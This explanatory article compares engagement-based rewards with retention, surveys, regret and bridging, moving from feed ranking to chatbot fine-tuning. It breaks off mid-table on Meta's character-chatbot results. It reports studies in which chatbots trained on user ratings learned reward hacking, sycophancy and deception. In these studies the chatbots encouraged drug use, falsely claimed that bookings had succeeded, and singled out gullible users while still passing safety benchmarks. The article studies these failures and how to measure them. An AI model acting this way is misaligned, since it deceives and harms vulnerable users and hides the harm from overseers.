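# Alternatives to engagement as a training reward: retention, surveys, regret and bridging, from recommender systems to generative models

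## What is wrong with rewarding engagement, and what has been proposed instead?

A recommender system is a program that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. Social media feeds, video sites, music services and online shops all use them. Large social platforms order items mostly by predicted engagement, which means what users do with content in the moment, such as clicking, watching, reacting or replying. Engagement is one kind of user signal, which is any measurement of users that a company can optimize a system for, from a thumbs-up to a survey answer.

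Companies that build chatbots also collect users' quick reactions and can train on them, so they face the same choice of signal. A system that learns to maximize a signal may do so by serving people better or by manipulating them, that is, by exploiting their biases or false beliefs. Critics of engagement think rewarding it encourages manipulation, and they have proposed four replacements: whether users come back, what they say when asked, what they later regret, and what people on opposing sides both approve of.

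### How a feed ranks content

A company may want revenue, or users who are still happy with the product in five years, but neither goal helps a program choose which of several hundred posts to show a user first. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, which defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Nearly every social platform ranks posts by engagement because every post produces this kind of feedback almost immediately.

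The documentation that X (2026), the company formerly called Twitter, published with the code of its "For You" feed lays out the steps. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from a search across everyone else's. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes in the user's recent history and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of each of 15 listed actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

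$$\text{score}(\text{user}, \text{post}) = \sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(a \mid \text{user}, \text{post})$$

Here *a* runs over the actions and $w_a$ is the weight of each. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

X released its weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of that action, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are so rare that, with a small weight, their predicted probabilities would never affect the order.

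Suppose three posts compete for the top of one user's feed. The weights below are X's and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Post | P(like), weight 0.5 | P(reply), weight 5 | P(copy link), weight 20 | P(report), weight −234 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of a new tax rule that affects the user | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Landscape by a photographer the user follows | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
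| Clickbait: a headline hints at a scandal that the article does not contain | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

The clickbait ranks first with twice the score of the runner-up, although the user is least likely to like it and most likely to report it. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 when the user does not follow its author, but the clickbait still ranks first after this discount, with a score of 0.38. Replies account for most of its lead. Many of them will be complaints that the article did not deliver what the headline promised, but the score gives complaints and compliments the same weight.

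Platforms have known about this weakness for a long time. YouTube ranked videos by the probability of a click until 2012, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts, and clickbait thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. But watch time is also a measure of engagement, and it has its own problems. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, it had no term for time spent on a post. Narayanan welcomed this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, because such a term would favor trashy content that people cannot help staring at. He also warned that platforms change their weights often. By August 2026, X's formula included dwell time, with a weight of 0.004 per second on JOPR's reading.

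### Why behavior can misreport what people want

Ranking by engagement rests on revealed preference, the idea from economics that what people choose shows what they want. People's choices often differ from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that a click is an ambiguous signal because the platform does not learn what the person's experience was after reading the article or watching the video. In the same interview, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, described a gap between what people want and what they "want to want". Users say in surveys that they would like more informative content and then engage with something else.

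Anger is one source of the gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers then compared the survey answers with the posts in two of each user's feeds, one showing accounts the user followed and the other the algorithmic "For You" page. The algorithm was more likely to lift a post into "For You" if the post clashed with the user's values, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. This makes it hard to treat a reply as a request for more of the same, though it does not show that these users were worse off, since people can have good reasons to read and answer their opponents. An earlier audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction,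 and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, likewise found that users did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's algorithm selected.

### More use with less welfare: a model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this worry into a mathematical model. It begins with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The eating looks the same in both cases, and even a kind host who misreads it makes things worse. The platform in the model likewise cares only about its users' welfare, not about advertising money, so the harm comes entirely from reading behavior as preference.

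Each user in the model consists of two selves. The impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. The reflective self ("system 2") gets a say only when the impulsive self is indifferent. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and it makes that decision with accurate expectations of how the visit will go. Four quantities describe the situation:

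- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper's word for this is "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item. After that the user would like to leave but stays for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs the user $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives the expected welfare $S$ and the expected session length $T$ of a user who visits:

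$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$.

Moreishness enters the two formulas with opposite signs. Take $W = 1$, $\bar v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, and let the platform make its content steadily more moreish while changing nothing else:

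| Moreishness *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| higher | 0 | 0 |

Sessions triple in length while welfare falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare. As long as the user still gains something from visiting, the platform can lengthen the session by adding a little more moreishness, so engagement peaks at the point where the gain runs out. Beyond that point, the user quits altogether. A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise month after month until the user went "cold turkey", with no warning in the data.

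Better content can produce the same increase in session length. If moreishness is zero and $q$ rises until the reflective self wants 15 items per visit, welfare rises to 30. A 15-item session can therefore be worth either 30 or nothing to the user, and the platform cannot tell which from the session's length.

In the paper's model, engagement does not always mislead, because content that hooks people can also be content they value. If each step in moreishness also raises an item's value, welfare at first grows along with engagement. With the numbers above, and a value that rises from 3 to 4 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1, welfare peaks at a moreishness of about 0.55, while engagement keeps growing until about 0.94. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive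 self, because content can hold people longer by delivering its value more slowly, as when a long series of instructional videos does the job of one short one.

All of this is theoretical. The model treats items as independent draws from a fixed distribution and leaves out lasting changes in the user, such as habits. It shows how more use can accompany lower welfare, but it cannot be used to estimate how often that happens on a real platform.

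### What a thumbs-up has in common with a like

A chatbot runs on a generative model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing. It can then continue a text in many styles but has no particular tendency to give helpful answers. Developers instill that tendency through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, here to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

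The reward usually starts with people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. There are far too few such choices to cover everything the chatbot might write, so developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the human judgment. It assigns each answer *y* to a request *x* a number $r(x,y)$. A common recipe adjusts these numbers until they fit the raters' choices through the formula

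$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2 points, its chance is about 88%. The chatbot then writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how much the chatbot can change to raise its score.

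A company can replace the raters with its own users. It puts a thumbs-up button under each answer, trains a reward model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up, and fine-tunes the chatbot using that prediction as the reward. $P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid \text{request}, \text{answer})$ then plays the same role as $P(\text{like} \mid \text{user}, \text{post})$ in a feed. Thumbs-ups and likes are cheap to collect and plentiful, and both record a reaction from the first moments after reading.

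The two-selves problem also affects chatbot feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and rate the answer highly. Asked in advance, the same person would have wanted to hear about the hole in the budget. The rating doesn't show which of these preferences it reflects, and the user gives it before the business has earned or lost any money. Paid raters who compare answers carefully avoid some of this problem because the plan isn't theirs and flattery affects them less, but they also judge the answer before anyone has acted on it.

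### Four proposed replacements

Retention is whether a user comes back to a product within a stated period, such as the next day or days 8 to 14. It should not reflect momentary impulse, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to visit, while the impulsive self prolongs the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people come as well as how long they stay. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls for experiments of a year or more to measure long-term value.

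Another proposal is to use item-level surveys, in which a platform asks users about one piece of content or one answer, for example whether it was worth their time. The platform then trains a model to predict the replies and ranks by the predictions, which should remove the ambiguity of a click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Stray, Iyer et al., 2024) argues for signals of this sort. The paper came out of a day-long workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms.

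Measures of regret are meant to correct for judgments made too early. Experienced regret is a person's later wish that they had chosen or spent their time differently. Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing the time people want to spend on a platform with the time they do spend, and take the term "regretful use" from earlier work by Cho and colleagues. The counterpart for chatbots is hindsight feedback, in which raters judge advice after seeing the real or simulated outcome of following it.

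An item gets a high bridging score only when people who usually disagree both approve of it. Bridging is a response to the partisan bias of engagement ranking, which rewards whatever delights one side or enrages the other. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn set out the approach in *Bridging Systems*, and Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms A Discussion Guide* lists that paper among the ways to go beyond engagement.

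### The case for trusting behavior

Some people who want to replace engagement also offer arguments for it. Stray told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, adds that ranking by predicted engagement raises long-run retention. Watching something for an hour means giving up that hour, whereas a survey respondent gives up nothing by choosing the answer that sounds best. A person who asks for foreign reporting and then watches football every night may have been wrong about their own tastes.

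Survey answers do not always favour high-minded content either. Cunningham reports that platforms surveying their users were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes towards content the company considered sensitive, including nudity, bad language and partisan speech. Staff had hoped that users would share the company's view of what a good feed contains.

The two-selves model is open to the charge of paternalism because it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Its welfare formula leaves out the impulsive self's pleasure, so an evening of silly videos after a hard day counts as a pure loss from the moment the reflective self loses interest. Many people would disagree with that description of their own evenings. A company that ranks by "better" preferences also has to decide which of a person's wishes are better, and it may well pick those that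 suit its advertisers or its critics.

Hendrix put a version of this objection to Stray and Iyer, saying that platforms are making "social engineering decisions". Iyer replied that declining to choose is also a choice, since there is no natural reason that political or health content should compete for engagement. Iyer added that publishers had told Meta its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks engagement ranking is neutral. It does less to justify any particular replacement, since a company can admit that it has to choose and still choose badly on a user's behalf.

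Letting users choose for themselves would meet more of the objection. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a system in which people set weights on basic values, a language model labels the values each post expresses, and the system reorders the feed to match. Epstein warns in the Stanford HAI article that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes. By the estimate Stray gave Hendrix, only 1% or 2% of users touch the controls that platforms already offer, so the company's default determines what almost everyone sees first.

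## Why is a reward easier to exploit when a model writes the content?

A feed can rank clickbait first only if somebody has written it. If 500 posts compete for a user's screen, a flawed score can at worst pick the most harmful of them. A chatbot writes its own text, so it isn't limited to what people have already written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, it can produce about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 fragments, and fine-tuning pushes it toward those with the highest predicted ratings. Some of those texts may please users without helping them, in ways nobody has thought of trying.

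A post also has many readers, so if it deceives people, some of them will notice, and a moderator can look at the same post. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the model can tailor it to what that person has just revealed about themselves.

### Human creators adapt too, but more slowly

People also tailor content to the ranking rule, as YouTube's clickbait thumbnails showed. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) treats this as a game in which each creator chooses content to get as much exposure as possible from a fixed recommender. In the model of *Performative Recommendation* (2023), creators alter their items in response to the ranking system, and each alteration takes some effort. Over time, the available content shifts toward whatever the ranking system scores highly.

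The difference between ranking and generation is therefore one of degree and speed. Each attempt takes a creator time and risks their reputation, and they often don't know how changing a video will affect how the recommender represents it. During fine-tuning, a program scores thousands of attempts and adjusts the model after each batch, with each attempt taking very little time or computation. The gap is narrowing because creators can now have language models write their posts.

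### How fine-tuning amplifies rare answers

A formula makes the penalty for drifting from the original model precise. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, let $\pi$ be the same probability for the trained model, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

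The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from its original behavior. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its original behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a small $\beta$ as permitting more aggressive pursuit of reward.

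The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the objective, so $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ must be equal for all answers, and solving for $\pi$ gives the exponential. This is the Boltzmann distribution, long known in physics. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

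The exponential can make a rare answer common. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Plain answers are useful. Flattering answers are less useful but get better ratings, and manipulative answers harm the user but get the best ratings. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Plain | Flattering | Manipulative | Average signal | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 | | |
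| Signal | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | | |
| Share before training | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Share at β = 1 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Share at β = 0.5 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Share at β = 0.25 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 2.37 | −0.36 |

The damage is hard to see at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.25$ nearly two thirds of the answers are manipulative and the average user would be better off without the chatbot. The average signal has still more than doubled, so anyone tracking only the signal would miss the harm, as with session length in the two-selves model.

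The jump comes from the gap in signal between two answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains that training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. Manipulative answers score 2 points higher than plain ones, so training raises their odds about 7-fold at $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000-fold at $\beta = 0.25$.

Training of this kind can only amplify answers that the original model might already give. This limit offers little protection, because current models can write manipulative text when it serves a goal they have been given. In the *CogManip* (2026) tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 used emotional pressure when instructed to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent.

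Rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the one that scores best, has no $\beta$ but leads to the same result. Suppose the model above writes 16 answers to each request. At least one of them is manipulative 1.6% of the time, and whenever one is, it scores best. A feed would stop after picking the best of 16 posts, but developers can train the model to imitate the best answers and then repeat the process. If the imitation is perfect, the manipulative share of the model's answers rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, then 23%, then 98%.

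Retraining a model several times also weakens the KL penalty if developers measure drift from the latest version each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, $k$ such rounds at a given $\beta$ give the same result as a single round at $\beta/k$. Four rounds at $\beta = 1$ would therefore produce the bottom row of the table. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar rewards, but the repeated rounds gave significantly better true quality, so the formula is only a rough guide to real training.

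Optimizing an imperfect reward does not always go wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the result depends on how often the reward makes very large errors. If larger errors become rare fast enough, loosening the penalty can keep raising true value. Otherwise, a model can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than before. The reward models they measured appeared to be the safer kind. That is somewhat reassuring when errors are random, but manipulation is a worse case because the answers that the signal overrates most are also the ones that do harm.

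### An experiment with simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn such behavior from users' ratings. They used four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for something harmful, such as drug use, gambling or violence | To encourage it |
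| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking or skipping medication | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political leaning in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

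The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second copy played the user, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini played the user more realistically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations.

In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on both groups, using a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, and used the new version in the next round. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

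Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a chef who had promised his wife to stay clean after an overdose, wondered about taking heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called a small hit a great idea. It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection probably wouldn't matter much. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters became more harmful under the same training too.

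The researchers had built some of this into the settings. The booking tool always failed, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it, and every user gave ratings that rewarded bad behavior. Because lying was always rewarded, it is not very surprising that the chatbot learned to lie.

More worryingly, the chatbot still learned harmful behavior when only a few users rewarded it. In the therapy setting, the researchers made 2% of users gullible and the rest independent, and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while treating the others properly. For example, one user had been shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his wife needed to be more submissive when they described him as gullible.

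The chatbot could also use less obvious clues. Follow-up tests used equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward harmful answers. In another, the opening situations were identical, so it had to identify vulnerable users from the conversation. It made many mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

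Standard tests did not detect the change. The published version of the study, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), includes scores on a benchmark for sycophancy (unjustified agreement, praise or validation by a model). Lower scores are better, and the chatbot scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after learning to target the 2%. The benchmark questions do not come from gullible users in distress, so they never set off the harmful behavior.

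### Why the safeguards failed

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have concluded that the model had become safer.

Next, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking. For instance, it suggested to a film fan that a whole weekend of subtitles might be tiring.

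The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the filter often did not flag subtle persuasion as harmful.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated users can show that a training method will find and exploit a weakness if some users have it, but not how many real people have it or how strongly it would affect their ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users do not represent real users in general, but argue that the result still matters if a small minority of real users would give ratings like theirs.

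Some users give high ratings to chatbot conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-ups more often than average. Training on these ratings would therefore reward a chatbot for such conversations, but the study did not train a model on them, so it does not show what a chatbot would learn.

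In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on preferences collected from 1,500 people, then asked 530 of them to talk to several versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned versions, which were also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. These effects were much milder than those with simulated users, though the researchers did not retrain the models over many rounds.

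The same study tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each participant. They ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but predicted individual judgments poorly, talked about different topics and were far more alike than real people. Simulated people may also lack the biases that a manipulative model would exploit. For example, real users tend to disclose more when they have explicit control over their data, but *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that some simulated users disclosed less with such control.

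Gains from simulation can still carry over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated readers would prefer. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. After training, one model's social media posts beat those of its original version in 57.5% of contests, while disinformation in its posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

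Deception probably explains little of that preference. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3%. The other model's rate rose from 0.9% to at least 1.3%, but its pitches became barely more popular. The experiment is better evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest than it is evidence that dishonesty wins approval.

### When the system changes the person who gives the reward

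A system that deals with someone repeatedly can change what that person wants, as well as exploit their unreliable judgment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he rates the experience at −100 but becomes a believer. He then sincerely approves of the change and rates each later showing at +100. His total rating is zero after two showings and positive from the third onward, so a system that maximizes his total over three or more steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

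A company could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences. That protects him if he starts out as a skeptic. But if he was already a believer when the company recorded his preferences, the system would be rewarded for keeping him one even if he later had doubts. RLHF has a different problem because raters normally judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that wins them over counts in its favor, whether a good argument or flattery.

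A longer time horizon weakens a system's incentive to influence people in some ways and strengthens it in others. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, so a system rewarded only for the next click will favor it, while one rewarded over the next year may not. But a system rewarded over a year can also increase its reward by slowly changing a person's tastes, which would never work within a day. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no time horizon removes this incentive in every case.

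You also can't tell from the ratings whether an influence is bad. The ratings in the conspiracy theory example would be the same for a reluctant child who came to love piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often has to do nothing. Such caution would rule out much of what a good tutor or therapist does.

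### Four questions to ask about a signal

A company that is thinking of training a model on a signal can ask four questions about it.

1. Can the output alter the judgment without improving the outcome? A chatbot can persuade a user that a hotel booking went through, but it cannot put the booking in the hotel's records by saying so. A reward based on those records would be harder to earn by lying.

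2. Does the judgment come before the outcome is known? A user who rates advice straight away, as in the business-plan example, can only rate how good it sounds.

3. Can an average hide harm to a few? If 98% of users each gain 1 point and the other 2% each lose 10, the average still rises by 0.78. When a model can tell the two groups apart, training can increase the harm to the small group while the average goes on improving.

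4. Has anyone tested the signal under optimization, or only found that it correlates with something good? A correlation in ordinary data covers few of the answers that training may make common. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would contain about one manipulative answer, and after training at β = 0.25 it would contain about 646.

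## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' quick reactions?

Meta has tried this on real users and published two detailed accounts of the results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both teams raised the metrics they targeted, but Nie and colleagues concluded that a model should not be trained directly on predictions of users' reactions.

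### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta AI users can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart, but only about one message in a thousand receives one. Han and colleagues still preferred hearts to other signals, partly because hearts had the strongest link to retention. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for things like how many prompts each user wrote that first day.

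| If this share of a user's first-day reactions is 10 points higher | The odds of returning change by |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-ups | +5% |
| Thumbs-downs | −7% |

For a user with a 20% chance of returning, 8% higher odds mean a 21.3% chance. Hearts may not cause any of this difference, since people who like the product from the start probably give more hearts and come back more often.

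The team then trained a small Llama 3 model on a million responses as a reward model. It predicted the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. They over-sampled hearts so that 10% of the examples had one. On new data, the model scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset those low scores.

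Next, they fine-tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Training used repeated rejection sampling, with four answers to each request and a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

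| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in offline tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

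The gain from the moderate version is uncertain, much more so than the 28% gain. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from below 1% to almost 19%, and even that is too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent when many came from the same users.

Helpfulness scores have no natural unit, but the formula that links reward scores to raters' choices can convert them into how often a rater would prefer one answer to another. A drop of 0.25 means that a rater would pick the baseline's answer over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. Han and colleagues call the moderate version a healthy balance, which is fair for helpfulness, but safety violations rose by about an eighth at the moderate weight, and tripling that weight did not raise them further.

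It is also unclear whether the extra hearts improved retention, because Han and colleagues report no retention results from the live test. The 28% increase in hearts was only 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to return at the rate in the first table, and if that table counts hearts as a share of responses, the increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

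Training on heart reactions made the chatbot more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks, but the length of its responses barely changed. Heart reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

It also began to end conversations for no reason. One high-scoring reply to a greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye several times in a row. "Bye! Sending Love!" became a typical closing line. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

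People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and the last message is often a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The user's decision to leave led to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two go together. Fine-tuning then made the chatbot say goodbye to people who weren't planning to leave.

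This reward hacking is fairly harmless, since a user can see at once that something is wrong. Subtler changes are easier to miss. Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. The loss of follow-up questions may matter more. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline reply included a question about what was on their mind, while the reply with the higher heart score left it out and offered reassurance and a list of resources.

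### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

Han and colleagues tested their reward model before using it for training. For each of ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the average heart score the model predicted on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts Meta had seen in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Their scores differed because of ordinary qualities, such as a warmer tone, that do bring hearts. The test covered only the kinds of answers these versions gave, which probably included very few of the needless farewells that training later made common. Similarly, a vocabulary test can be a good measure of how widely pupils read until teachers hand out the word list.

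The predictions held up fairly well. The average predicted score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by about 10% and 28%. The assumption that a heart marks a better answer was weaker. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would reward unnecessary goodbyes if users gave them hearts.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou, argues for training on users' actual responses because a model can exploit a reward model's errors. This removes the prediction errors, but it doesn't help when the responses themselves are misleading. In Kuaishou's live tests, time spent in the app rose by about 0.3% whether the recommender was trained on actual responses or with a reward model.

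### Fifteen generations of chat characters

Nie and colleagues aimed to increase engagement itself, which they measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at least once.

They tested the first seven versions mostly inside the company. After the public launch in July 2024, they deployed eight more and compared each with the model then in use in a seven-day live test. The table also shows the win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's answer above the old one's. "Internal" conversations come from annotators and other testers.

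| Version | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
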